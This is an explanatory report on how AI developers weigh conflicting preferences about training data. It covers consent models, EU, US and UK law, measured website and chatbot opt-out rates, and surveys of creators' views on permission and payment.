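# Combining conflicting preferences about the use of data in AI training

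## What is a developer deciding when it sets a policy on training data?

Artificial intelligence models such as chatbots and image generators learn from training data made by people: articles, books, photographs, songs, posts and private conversations. These people disagree about whether companies may use their work and words for training, for which purposes, and in return for what. A developer, the organisation that builds a model, has to turn that disagreement into a training policy that sets out which data it trains on, for what purpose, with whose permission and on what terms.

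The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) describes a large language model, the kind behind most chatbots, as a complex neural network that learns to generate language through automated processing of large volumes of text. Software feeds the network a stretch of text, the network predicts what comes next, and the software adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve its predictions slightly. The model is the set of numbers that results from repeating this process an enormous number of times. It doesn't contain a stored collection of documents, although it can sometimes reproduce a passage almost word for word.

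*Meta starts AI training with personal data* (HmbBfDI, 2025), a notice from Hamburg's data protection authority, warns that current technology cannot remove the influence of a person's data from a trained model, so an objection made after training affects only future training. A developer therefore has to settle its policy before it trains, usually before it has heard from most of the people concerned.

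A developer gets training data by two main routes. It can gather data from outside, by crawling the web with automated programs or by licensing collections from whoever controls them. Or it can use what people supply while using a service, such as a picture they post or a question they type into a chatbot. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has used both routes. It had already trained on public web pages and licensed material. From 27 May 2025, it planned to train on the public posts, comments, photos and videos of adult European users, including everything they had already posted. How much say people had depended on the route. Account holders could object without giving reasons, but people without an account had to fill in a more detailed form and attach supporting documents. The HmbBfDI, Hamburg's data protection authority, found no option to object to the use of conversations with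 Meta's chatbot.

### Who has a stake in one photograph

Suppose a freelance photographer takes a portrait of a street musician. An agency licenses the picture, a magazine publishes it on its website, and a reader copies it to a social network. The table gives each party one preference it could reasonably hold.

| Party | Link to the photograph | What they might want |
|---|---|---|
| Author (the photographer) | Took it | No training without payment and credit |
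| Rightholder (here the agency, if the contract gives it control) | Sells permission to use it | To sell a training licence too |
| Website owner (the magazine) | Runs the page that crawlers visit | To stay visible in AI search |
| Platform (the social network) | Hosts the reader's copy | To train its own model on it |
| Chatbot user | Uploads it to ask about the instrument | An answer, and no further use of the chat |
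| Person in the data (the musician) | Their face is in it | To stay out of every model |
| Developer | Wants it as an example | Varied data, cheaply and lawfully |
| The public | Uses the finished model | A model that knows instruments, and photographers who can still make a living |

Several of these people can give an instruction that another can undo. Barbara Rasin, writing as a law student for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, points out that an artist can refuse crawlers on a personal website and the work can still end up in a dataset through a copy on Instagram. Similarly, an objection to Meta does not cover photos of the objector on other people's accounts, so the HmbBfDI suggests asking those account holders to object or to delete the photos.

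A similar problem arose in Germany, where the stock photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit association that had built a freely available dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs. An image agency had stated a refusal on its website, which raised the question of whose refusal it was. According to Lawenda's *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg attributed it to the photographer and treated the agency as a licensee. Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026, and Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date for its ruling.

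Songs divide the interests further, because composers and singers often sign their exclusive rights over to a producer. The producer can then permit a use that the singer dislikes, and may keep most of the money. Belgium has tried to separate payment from permission for streaming and content-sharing services, though not for AI. Under its 2022 law, authors and performers keep a right to payment that they cannot waive or transfer, even after assigning their other rights. An adviser to the EU's top court saw no objection in principle to that split, although he found some of the detailed rules contrary to EU law, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026).

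### Ways of asking, and what an answer is worth

Under an opt-out arrangement, a developer may use a person's data unless that person refuses. ("Opt-out" also means the refusal itself.) Under an opt-in arrangement, the developer may use the data only if the person agrees. The two differ in their default, which is what happens to the data if the person does nothing. Active choice sets no default and requires the person to answer yes or no.

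All of these exist on the web today. Squarespace, which hosts websites, offers a setting against AI crawlers that is off until the owner turns it on. IdoSell, a Polish platform for online shops, keeps AI crawlers out unless the merchant lets them in. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, asks the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers, which comes close to active choice. Lawenda documents all three. In the first two cases, the platform decides for customers who never look at the setting.

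Many people would also give conditional consent, which is agreement that depends on terms such as payment, credit, purpose or type of developer. The photographer might let a university train on the portrait for free but charge a company. Purpose alone can matter. Meta, for example, uses its users' public posts both to improve its own products and to train Llama, a language model that other organisations use outside Meta's networks. Someone could accept one of those uses and object to the other, and a single yes-or-no switch couldn't record that preference.

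People tend to conflate preferences, consent and rights in public debate. A preference is what someone wants, consent is permission that someone gives, and a right is a claim that binds others whatever the majority wants.

A person's preferences, consent and rights can easily differ. The photographer may dislike AI training and still sign a contract that allows it, because the agency accepts pictures only on those terms. The musician may be delighted by the idea of appearing in a dataset but never have been asked for consent. If one photographer has a right to refuse and uses it, the refusal stands even if every other photographer in the catalogue is enthusiastic. A developer can count preferences, weigh them and compromise among them, but it cannot treat a right as another preference to be weighed. If people have a preference but no right behind it, nobody is obliged to follow it, however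 many people share it, and the developer decides what to do through its own policy.

### The legal floor in December 2026

In the European Union, the central rule on copyright is Article 4 of the 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market. It creates an exception that lets anyone, including commercial developers, copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them. The directive defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. The exception does not apply if rightholders have "expressly reserved" the use "in an appropriate manner", which for online content can include machine-readable means (Article 4(3)). In practice, rightholders usually do this with a line in a website's robots.txt file, which lists what automated crawlers may fetch. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI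 Act, the EU's general law on AI, obliges providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these reservations.

Whether the exception covers the training of language models is close to settled. In the first generative-AI case to reach the Court of Justice, a Hungarian web publisher sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, advised the court on 3 November to reject the questions about training as hypothetical, since nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. He answered them anyway, concluding that the exception generally permits training, but warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. The judges have yet to rule, and his opinion does not bind them. He was stricter about chatbots that fetch news articles live to answer a question. In his view,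 this can infringe a publisher's rights if, for instance, the answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

*The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) criticizes the opinion's assumptions about bargaining. It counts 34 premises about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central premise is that publishers can bargain with companies like Google, which Schrepel notes no competition authority has found. This is a fair concern about any system that relies on refusal, because a publisher that cannot realistically refuse has a right it can't use, and its silence is poor evidence that it agrees.

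It is also unclear what counts as a valid refusal. Lawenda compares five national versions of Article 4(3) and finds that Germany accepts only a machine-readable reservation for online works, Poland also requires metadata, and Slovakia's text does not require any particular form. In the LAION case, one Hamburg court suggested that a sentence in ordinary language might count as machine-readable, and the appeal court called the question disputed. A court in Amsterdam found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers.

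Personal data falls under a different law, the General Data Protection Regulation. Meta relies on "legitimate interests", a ground that lets a company process personal data without asking first, provided that the interests of the people concerned do not override its own. Those people have a right to object under Article 21, so EU law gives something like an opt-out both to them and to rightholders, who can reserve their works.

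The United States has no such mechanism. Developers there rely on fair use, a defence that allows some uses of protected works without permission, depending on factors such as the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the original. In June 2025 a federal judge held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025). Anthropic settled the case for $1.5 billion, and the settlement won approval in July 2026 (Mills, *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, 2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* explains that the *Bartz* ruling and another from the same month, *Kadrey v. Meta*, were limited to the records before the two courts, so later cases will depend on their own facts.

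The first ruling from a US appeals court went against the developer. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit held that Ross Intelligence had not made fair use of 2,243 headnotes, short summaries of points of law, from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. Ross had used them to train a system meant to compete with Westlaw. In *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, Brinsa (2026) regards that purpose as decisive for the court. The ruling's reach is uncertain. The judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the reasoning in pending generative-AI cases.

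An opt-out has little legal effect under fair use. A developer whose defence succeeds may train on a work even if its author objected, and one whose defence fails cannot treat the author's silence as permission.

The United Kingdom has not settled on a policy. Its government used to favour a copyright exception with an opt-out, much like the EU's, but dropped that as its preferred option in March 2026, after a consultation in which few respondents supported it. Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the parliamentary committee on culture and media, complained in an October letter to the responsible minister that the government had still not said what regulation it intends (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). The government has also yet to complete a promised review of how creators can control their works online.

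Case law has not filled the gap. The photo agency Getty Images lost its main copyright claim against Stability AI in the High Court, which held that Stability's image generator is not an infringing copy because it does not store copies of works. In a case about song lyrics, a German court found that ChatGPT did infringe by storing them. *AI, Copyright, and the Commons* (Hollich, 2026) lists both outcomes. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026.

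### What the law leaves open

Most of these rules permit training without requiring it. Article 4 allows a developer to copy works that carry no reservation, but the developer can still ask first, pay, or exclude a whole category of work. Fair use and legitimate interests leave developers the same freedom. Meta, for example, could have asked its users to opt in instead of relying on legitimate interests.

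The law also protects particular people against particular acts, which leaves gaps. A photographer who has signed away the relevant rights may no longer be able to reserve them, but a developer can still choose to honour that photographer's wishes. It can accept a refusal in plain English while the courts are still deciding whether such a refusal is legally valid. It can give chatbot users the same form that it gives people who post photographs. Because one model serves users in many countries, the developer must also either apply the strictest country's rule everywhere or track which country each work and each act of copying belongs to. Each of these choices means losing data, spending money or doing more work, and no court has yet made them for the developer.

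The largest choice left to the developer is whether to train on the work of people who have not said what they want. Refusals are rare. Lawenda found opt-outs on between 0.70% and 3.82% of reachable websites on lists from five European countries, and platforms had set many of those opt-outs by default. But when researchers and governments ask creators directly, most of those who answer object to training without permission. A developer would train on nearly everything if it looked only at refusals, but on very little without asking if it looked only at surveys. Most people have neither refused nor answered a survey, so the developer has to include or exclude their work without having heard from them.

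## How many people and websites opt out of AI training?

About one in 75 websites on the national webs of five European countries refuses AI training, while about half of news publishers block at least one AI crawler. Both counts are recent and probably sound, but they differ because they cover different websites and define refusal differently. Counts of people are much scarcer because companies rarely publish how many of their users have opted out.

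### One site in 75

The low figure comes from Lawenda, whose crawler visited every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on lists taken from Common Crawl in October 2026. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages and the main source of web data for AI training. Of these domains, 3,445,751 answered at least one request, and 45,837 of those (1.33%) carried a refusal. Germany had the lowest rate at 0.70%, followed by Poland at 2.08%, Slovakia at 2.94% and the Czech Republic at 3.82%.

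A site counted as opting out if its robots.txt file named a generative-AI crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, and barred it from the whole site. Sites also counted if they used one of the newer signals for objecting directly to training, or refused in ordinary language in one of a few standard files. A ban on all crawlers did not count, because the owner may not have been thinking of AI. Including such bans would have moved the range only slightly, to between 1.19% and 4.03%. Refusals in terms of service also have little effect on the range, because they concern less than 0.1% of reachable sites in every country.

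The classification seems reliable. A language model labelled 300 of the sites without seeing the results, and its labels matched on 299. The rates are more likely to be too low than too high, partly because some site owners block AI crawlers through a company such as Cloudflare, which leaves no trace in the files that Lawenda collected.

### Who wrote the refusal

Most site owners do not write their own robots.txt file. The company that supplies their shop software or hosting generates one, often for thousands of customers. To find out who had set each refusal, Lawenda compared the files with the templates of known vendors. Lawenda counted a refusal of AI training as a vendor default if the template included it unless the customer changed it, and as a vendor option if the customer had to switch it on. Some files matched no template but were byte-for-byte identical on two or more sites, which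 suggests a plugin or a copied list. Lawenda counted the rest as individual files, each written for one site.

A single template from Shoptet, a Czech platform for online shops, produces 78% of all Czech opt-outs and 70% of Slovak ones. Without it, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84% and the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%, close to the rates elsewhere. In archived copies of 25 Shoptet shops, a line refusing AI training appeared on 23 between mid-August and mid-September 2026. A single software release is a more likely explanation than 23 shopkeepers reaching the same view within a month. Shoptet's help pages also list the refusal as the default, and a trial shop opened in November had it preselected.

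Lawenda uses the term "delegated consent" for a platform or host setting the preference signal on behalf of its users. Vendor defaults account for 15% to 78% of opt-outs, depending on the country, and explain most of the difference in opt-out rates between countries. The Czech and Slovak laws word the opt-out differently, yet the two countries have similar rates because the same platform serves both markets. In a statistical breakdown, platforms accounted for 90% of the gap between the Czech Republic and Germany and 84% of the gap between Slovakia and Germany.

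Websites refuse AI crawlers far more often when their vendor sets the refusal by default. IdoSell's default block is present on 95% of its Polish shops, and Shoptet's default line is present on 60% to 67% of its shops in the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Hungary. Cloudflare offers a similar refusal that customers must switch on, and between 0.32% and 2.09% of the sites it serves use it. Squarespace's switch is used by 0.19% of its live sites, although in 2025 Liu and colleagues found that 17% of artists' Squarespace sites used it.

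Refusals reach 60% to 95% of a vendor's sites when they are on by default, but at most 2.1% when owners must switch them on. These figures don't come from an experiment, and a Polish shopkeeper may well differ from a typical Cloudflare customer. But even the smallest gap is nearly thirtyfold, which is hard to explain by differences of opinion.

Delegated consent also benefits AI developers. When a platform's template doesn't refuse AI crawlers, all its customers' sites stay open to them, even though those customers haven't made a decision either.

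Few website owners seem to write their own opt-outs. Individual files make up 42% of opt-outs in Poland, 51% in Hungary and 58% in Germany, but a check suggested that software had also generated 43% of these individual files. After Lawenda ignored trivial differences between files, such as the site's own name, only 0.23% to 0.44% of reachable sites had a unique opt-out file. This count leaves out owners who deliberately opted out by installing a plugin or turning on Cloudflare's setting.

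### The refusals that Common Crawl misses

Counts of opt-outs that use lists of websites from Common Crawl tend to miss sites that block its crawler, CCBot. CCBot obeys robots.txt, so these sites rarely enter the archive from which the lists are built.

Slovakia's registry publishes the names of all 493,505 registered .sk domains, which let Lawenda measure how many opt-outs the Common Crawl list misses. Of 10,000 domains drawn at random, 7,787 had reachable sites, and 4.30% of those sites opted out (95% confidence interval 3.87% to 4.78%). The rate on the Common Crawl list was 2.94%, so the list missed about a third of Slovak opt-outs. The difference comes from sites that block CCBot, which made up 2.75% of the sampled sites off the list and only 0.35% of those on it. Opt-outs that did not name CCBot were about equally common in both groups.

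The random sample also weakens the claim that platforms account for most opt-outs. Vendor defaults produced 71% of opt-outs on the Slovak list but 30% in the random sample, where individual files were the largest group at 47%. Part of the reason is that Cloudflare's ready-made refusal blocks CCBot, and 46 of the 47 sampled sites that used it were missing from the list. The Czech figure of 78% may be too high for the same reason, but nobody can tell by how much because the other four registries keep their lists private.

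A developer that checks a dataset built from Common Crawl for opt-outs will undercount the objectors, because many of them have already kept their pages out of the archive.

### Popular sites and news publishers

Popular sites opt out far more often. Lawenda compared the national lists with Tranco, a ranking of popular websites, and found that ranked sites opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as unranked ones. Of the 131 German sites in Tranco's top 10,000, 41 opted out.

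Counts based on popular sites therefore give much higher rates. In Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), which covers 11,100 top landing pages, 12.7% of sites named an AI crawler in a rule restricting it, and another 27.2% blocked all bots. Zyte, which sells web-scraping tools, adds these figures together for its headline claim that nearly 4 in 10 sites effectively block AI.

That headline should be read with care, because a complete ban on bots would shut out search engines, which few popular sites can want. Many of these robots.txt files probably make exceptions for search crawlers or restrict only part of the site. Zyte describes AI as "caught by default, not by intent" on these sites. Only 1.8% of sites explicitly permit AI, fewer than refuse it. The remaining 58% either have a robots.txt file that takes no position on AI or have no file at all.

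The share of websites that restrict AI crawlers varies widely by type of business. Among newspapers, 64% restrict at least one AI crawler by name, compared with 49% of publishing sites, 3% of restaurants and almost no outsourcing firms. Zyte attributes this to what each business sells, since newspapers, unlike outsourcing firms, have text to protect. That is plausible, but newspapers are also among the most likely to permit a crawler by name, and 10% of them do. They seem to pay more attention to AI crawlers in general, whether to restrict or permit them.

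A second count, IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, covers about 500 publishers. The IPTC, which develops technical standards for the news media, found that 49.1% of them block at least one of the 63 crawlers it tracks, a broad list that includes the Internet Archive's crawler. The count includes publishers that blocked the IPTC's own crawler, so it avoids the main weakness of lists built from Common Crawl.

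The rate for any single company is lower and varies. According to IPTC, 41.3% of publishers block CCBot, 38.1% block OpenAI's GPTBot, and 13.4% block DeepSeek's crawler. Of the publishers that block GPTBot, 14% don't block Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Some may have a reason to treat the two companies differently, while others may not have updated their block lists.

Calvano, in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, supports the second explanation with data on about 12.9 million websites. OpenAI published GPTBot's name in August 2023, and almost 125,000 sites added rules for it that month. By November, 578,000 sites had them. Anthropic's crawler first appeared in December 2023, in only 2,382 robots.txt files, and took four months to reach 30,000. Site owners refuse the crawlers they have heard of, so a developer with a little-known crawler will get fewer refusals, whatever people think of the developer.

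### Why 1% and 40% can both be right

| Share that refuses | Of what | What counts as a refusal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70% to 3.82% | Reachable sites on five national lists | Whole-site block on a named AI crawler, or another explicit refusal | Lawenda |
| 4.30% | Reachable sites in a random Slovak sample | The same | Lawenda |
| 12.7% | 11,100 top landing pages | A rule restricting a named AI crawler | Zyte |
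| 39.9% | The same pages | The same, or a block on all bots | Zyte |
| 38.1% | About 500 publishers | Block on GPTBot | IPTC |
| 49.1% | The same publishers | Block on any of 63 crawlers | IPTC |
| 64% | Newspapers among the top landing pages | A rule restricting a named AI crawler | Zyte |

Most of the increase comes from which sites are surveyed. A national list contains mostly small sites with few visitors, while a list of publishers contains companies whose product is text. The figures also depend on what counts as a refusal. Zyte's figure triples for the same pages when blocks on all bots are included.

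The share of sites that opt out also differs from the share of text those sites supply. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues examined the websites behind three collections of training data. Lawenda reports that they found restrictive robots.txt rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text, but on only 3.4% of a random sample of domains from the same collections.

The share of sites that opt out can be much smaller than the share of text a developer loses. Suppose a dataset covers 1,000 sites, and ten news sites supply half the words in equal amounts. If five of those ten opt out and no other site does, 0.5% of the sites have opted out, but the developer loses a quarter of the text.

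The right figure therefore depends on the question. A developer estimating how much text it would lose by honouring refusals should weight each site by the text it supplies, and should expect a figure far higher than 1%. To estimate how many website owners have refused, it should start from a random sample like the Slovak one and exclude refusals that platforms made for their customers.

Neither method counts authors. A newspaper's robots.txt file and a hobbyist's each count as one site, even though the newspaper's file covers the work of all its staff and freelancers, some of whom may disagree with it, and the hobbyist's covers one person.

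### Creators who had an offer in front of them

Calculating the share of people who opt out requires a list of everyone who had the choice, which a company has when it makes an offer to its members. AudioSparx, a music library, let its members opt out of a deal that allowed Stability AI to train on their music, and 10% did, according to *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*. The figure is second-hand and comes from an essay that argues against opt-out schemes. It is also a share of members, not of music, and a few prolific composers could have withdrawn far more than a tenth of the catalogue.

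Even so, 10% is several times the rate for ordinary websites. One reason may be that opting out was much easier for the members, because they faced one deal with one named developer and the library was able to ask them. Opting out is harder on the open web. The essay's author lists eight online services that carry their music or scores, and calls opting all of it out "all but impossible".

Even when opting out is easier, some people may not hear about it. When the online course platform Udemy ran an opt-out, some users were angry to find they had missed the deadline, so its count of refusals must have left out some people who would have refused.

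YouTube uses the opposite default. *Your content & third-party training* explains that other companies may train on a creator's videos only if the creator turns on a setting. Creators can allow particular companies or all of them. Every other rightsholder in a video must also agree, and YouTube does not arrange payment. Creators therefore gain little by opting in, so low uptake would not show that they object to training whatever the terms.

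YouTube gives no figure for uptake on that page, but it makes each video's permission status available through a public data interface, so an outside researcher could sample videos and estimate the rate. The estimate would be a share of videos rather than creators, and a video could be unavailable for training because one of several rightholders refused permission.

Deals between book publishers and their authors could provide better evidence than either of these cases. A publisher knows how many authors it asked, what it offered to pay, how many refused and how many never replied. If publishers reported those numbers separately, readers could see how many of the authors who didn't opt out had agreed and how many had just not replied.

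### Chatbot users

Chatbot users can also choose whether their chats are used for training, and for most of them the default setting allows it. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These six developers, which by some estimates account for nearly 90% of the US chatbot market, all appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose privacy policies do not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice inside its chatbot.

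Not every chatbot user can opt out of training. King and colleagues' comparison credits Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI with a clear way to opt out, though elsewhere they describe Google's as unclear. They found no clear way to opt out at Amazon or Meta. Their study describes policies from 2025, but the defaults have lasted. *Hey, You Should Probably Check Your Chatbot's Privacy Settings* (Kantrowitz, 2026) listed the same six companies in March, and *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reported in September that most major chatbots still train on consumer conversations by default.

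AI companies usually train on business customers' data only if those customers opt in. For example, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that the company may train on what individuals type into ChatGPT unless they opt out, but does not train on business customers' data unless they opt in. If OpenAI published how many individuals opt out and how many businesses opt in, outsiders could compare how often each group changes the default. The groups might differ for other reasons, though, because businesses have more confidential information to protect and more lawyers to review the terms.

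Anthropic has switched from an opt-in to an opt-out arrangement, as Wheeler (2025) documented in August 2025 in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Previously, Anthropic trained on conversations with its chatbot Claude only if users had turned the setting on. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* required people to make a selection by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude. This resembles active choice, except that Anthropic had enabled training by default, as Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI* pointed out.

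Anthropic should therefore know how many people said no when they had to answer. That number would be more informative than an ordinary opt-out rate because it would exclude people who never saw the question. Neither Anthropic nor any of the other five developers appears to have published the share of users who refuse.

Even a published opt-out rate would need a definition of refusal. Turning off Claude's model improvement setting, like objecting to Meta, affects only future training. Anthropic can still use conversations flagged by its safety systems for safety research and to improve its internal safety models, according to its *How do I change my model improvement privacy setting*.

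Surveys give a rough idea of what the companies' records might show. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 354 Americans who use chatbots for emotional support. Each person was shown four of nine privacy controls, so roughly 157 people saw the training opt-out, and 14% of them said they had used it in such conversations. By comparison, 46% of those shown the option to delete a conversation said they had used it. The respondents had unusually sensitive chats and were reporting their own behaviour, so the opt-out figure may not apply to chatbot users in general.

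Many users cannot have decided whether to opt out of training because they don't know they can. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a survey of 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least weekly in mid-2024. Only 14.1% knew that they could opt out, and 76.5% were not sure. The opt-out rate in that group can hardly have been above 14%, unless some people had opted out and forgotten.

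Awareness has remained low. DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026) found that 53% of 1,944 US adults surveyed in June 2026 did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. DuckDuckGo has an interest in that finding because it offers a private chatbot service, but the finding is consistent with the British result.

People may behave differently when the setting is in front of them. In a small study of students, *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), a privacy panel displayed the training option next to the chatbot. Four students opted out and five kept sharing. Nine people are far too few to estimate an opt-out rate, but their reasons varied. One of the four who opted out doubted that it would fully protect their information. One of the five who kept sharing had already removed most of the sensitive details,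 and another had intended to opt out but left the setting on after reading its description.

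## What do creators and users say they want?

Most creators who answer surveys want developers to ask permission before training on their work, and most want payment. They disagree far more about whether they would consent. The share who refuse outright is 9% in one survey of artists and 79% in one of Australian authors, and part of that gap comes from how the researchers asked the question.

Five surveys supply most of the evidence on creators. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* covers British novelists, literary agents and publishing staff. *A Brave New World?* reports a poll by the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), which collects money for UK writers when others use their work. *Australian Authors' Sentiment on Generative AI* (Liang, Barrington and colleagues, 2025) reports what payment authors said they would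 accept. Brand, Carrera and colleagues describe what academic authors told their publisher, MIT Press. *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of artists. The main source on ordinary users is a poll of German Meta users commissioned by noyb (2025), a privacy group.

| Survey | Who answered, and when | How they came to take part | Who ran or paid for it | How far it generalises |
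|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Cambridge | 258 novelists, 32 agents and 42 publishing staff, February to May 2025 | The university's summary does not say | University researcher, with public funding | Unclear; 90% of the novelists have traditional publishers |
| ALCS | 13,574 writers and estates, June to August 2024 | Email to members, and social media | ALCS | Moderately, to ALCS members |
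| Liang and colleagues | 419 authors and illustrators, late 2024 | Authors' society invited its members; three $200 prizes | Macquarie University, with the society's support | Poorly beyond the society |
| Brand and colleagues | Over 850 academic authors, late 2024 | MIT Press asked about 6,000; some 14% replied | MIT Press | Moderately, to the Press's authors |
| Lovato and colleagues | 459 artists, March to September 2023 | About half through social media, flyers and contacts, half from a commercial panel | Academic researchers | Poorly; anyone who identified as an artist could join |
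| noyb | 1,000 Meta users in Germany, June 2025 | Gallup Institute sample | noyb | Well, to German Meta users |

IFOW's *AI, Copyright, and the Future of the Novel* (2026) notes that the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a UK public funder, funded the Cambridge study through the BRAID UK programme. Several sponsors of the other surveys had a stake in the answers. ALCS would run the licences it asked about, and MIT Press wanted guidance on its own deals with AI companies. The creator surveys also reach mostly professionals who belong to a society or have a publisher. People who post recipes or holiday photos have supplied training data too, but these surveys are unlikely to include them.

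### Almost everyone wants to be asked

In an ALCS survey, 91% of writers said they should be asked for permission if AI models train on their work, and 3% said they should not. The figure was 98% in the first 400 or so replies to a survey by the Australian Society of Authors (2025). Almost all the creative workers interviewed for *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) also wanted a say.

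Writers can easily agree on ALCS's question, because those who would happily give permission and those who never would can both want to be asked. Publishers Weekly nonetheless reported that writers did not necessarily oppose training "provided that they had given permission (91%)". ALCS's question doesn't support that interpretation, which treats wanting to be asked as conditional acceptance of training.

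The Cambridge survey's main result on consent has a similar problem. In the survey, 86% of all respondents preferred an opt-in, but this was defined as rightholders giving permission first and getting paid accordingly. Collett, who ran the survey, also ties the figure to licensing and fair pay in *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (2025). The figure doesn't show how many respondents would still prefer an opt-in without payment, or how many would tolerate an opt-out that paid well.

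Ninety-three percent of the novelists said they would "probably" or "definitely" opt out if the UK adopted an opt-out system. They were predicting their own behaviour, and their answers didn't commit them to anything. Only 10% of AudioSparx's musicians opted out of an actual deal, though it involved just one AI company. The novelists also answered during a political dispute over the government's opt-out proposal, and 83% of all respondents thought the proposal would harm their industry.

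General hostility to AI doesn't explain these answers. Eighty percent of the Cambridge respondents agreed that AI benefits parts of society, and a third of the novelists used it in their writing process, mostly for tasks such as looking things up.

The answers may also go out of date quickly. In the Cambridge survey, 59% of novelists said they knew that AI companies had trained on their work. Only 8% of ALCS's respondents and 13% of the Australian authors had said the same a few months earlier. Between the surveys, *The Atlantic* published a searchable list of the pirated books that Meta had used, which is probably why so many more novelists were sure.

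### Being asked and saying yes

ALCS's survey is the clearest example of how wording changes the result. ALCS asked writers whether they would want to take part if it could secure compensation for AI training where individual licences aren't viable, and 81% said yes. Four questions later, it asked whether they would be happy to support a licence permitting the use of works to train AI systems. Only 48% said yes, while 17% said no and 35% were unsure.

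The same 13,574 people answered both questions, so at least 4,511 of them wanted a share of the compensation but did not say yes to the licence. Their answers are easy to reconcile. The first question mentions money and can be read as taking the training for granted, so a yes may just mean "if this is going to happen anyway, pay me". The second is about support for the training itself. One respondent made this distinction: "Remuneration can only be compensation for theft, not an implied retrospective licence."

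ALCS puts the 81% in its executive summary, and its chair cites that figure as evidence that writers are ready to engage with licensing. The 48% appears only in the data tables at the back. For a developer that wants to know how many writers would agree to training, the 48% is the better starting point. The 35% who were unsure also matter, since many writers told ALCS they needed to know more before deciding.

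Copyright Licensing New Zealand (CLNZ), the country's counterpart to ALCS, found much the same pattern in a far smaller group. In its *Writers & Publishers AI survey results* (2025), 55% of 120 writers and publishers wanted compensation if the organisation could secure it. When asked about a training licence or a levy on AI output, 30% were in favour, 34% were against and 36% were unsure. CLNZ calls the licensing answers largely inconclusive, which is fair for a sample of that size.

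Other surveys also included payment in the question. Authors Guild's *Survey Reveals 90 Percent of Writers Believe Authors Should Be Compensated* reports 65% support in the United States for a collective licensing system "to compensate authors". In the Cambridge survey, 48% of novelists wanted an industry body, such as a writers' union or society, to handle AI licensing, the most popular option. But that question was about who should run the licensing, so a novelist could answer it without intending to license anything.

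### Refusal at any price

Liang and colleagues came closest to measuring what would persuade authors to allow AI training on their works. They asked authors whether they would allow it for existing works, with or without compensation, and asked those who would accept money to write in the lowest amount they'd take. Regardless of payment, 79% would refuse for existing works and 77% for future works.

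Of the minority who would allow training on existing works, 76% expected money. Half of those who expected money wanted at least $1,000 per work, including 10% who wanted between $10,000 and $100,000 and 4% who wanted more than $100,000. These prices come from only about 67 people. Taken at face value, they mean about 8% of all respondents would accept just under $1,000 per work, in addition to the roughly 5% who did not ask for money.

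Authors were slightly less willing to license older works than newer ones. Liang and colleagues argue that if their objections were purely commercial, they should have been more willing, because older works have usually earned most of what they will earn. This is decent evidence that principle plays a part. However, an author who expects AI to take future work also has a commercial reason to withhold old books, and 70% of respondents thought it at least possible that AI would displace some of their income.

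Some of the 79% might still be persuaded, because the payment they refused was hypothetical and they gave up no money by saying no. A real contract that named the developer, the purpose and the sum might raise or lower the share who refuse.

Different questions in two other Australian surveys make this group harder to identify. In an earlier survey by the Australian Society of Authors, only 3% of respondents agreed to AI training on their books. The results grouped together another 92% who either disagreed or were "not sure, depending on the conditions of use", so they don't separate outright refusers from potential sellers. Copyright Agency's *Member survey on GenAI* found that 70% would be more supportive of AI development in Australia if creators were compensated for the use of their material overseas. That 70% could include people who would still be opposed, but less strongly.

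### Credit, purpose and free sharing

Academic authors seem more open to training than novelists. In the MIT Press survey, 50% were open to licensing their books or actively supported it under certain conditions, and about 10% were undecided. Another 3% supported training without consent, payment or credit, and 3% supported it without consent or payment as long as they got credit. Brand and colleagues give no percentage for authors who opposed training, but these figures leave about a third.

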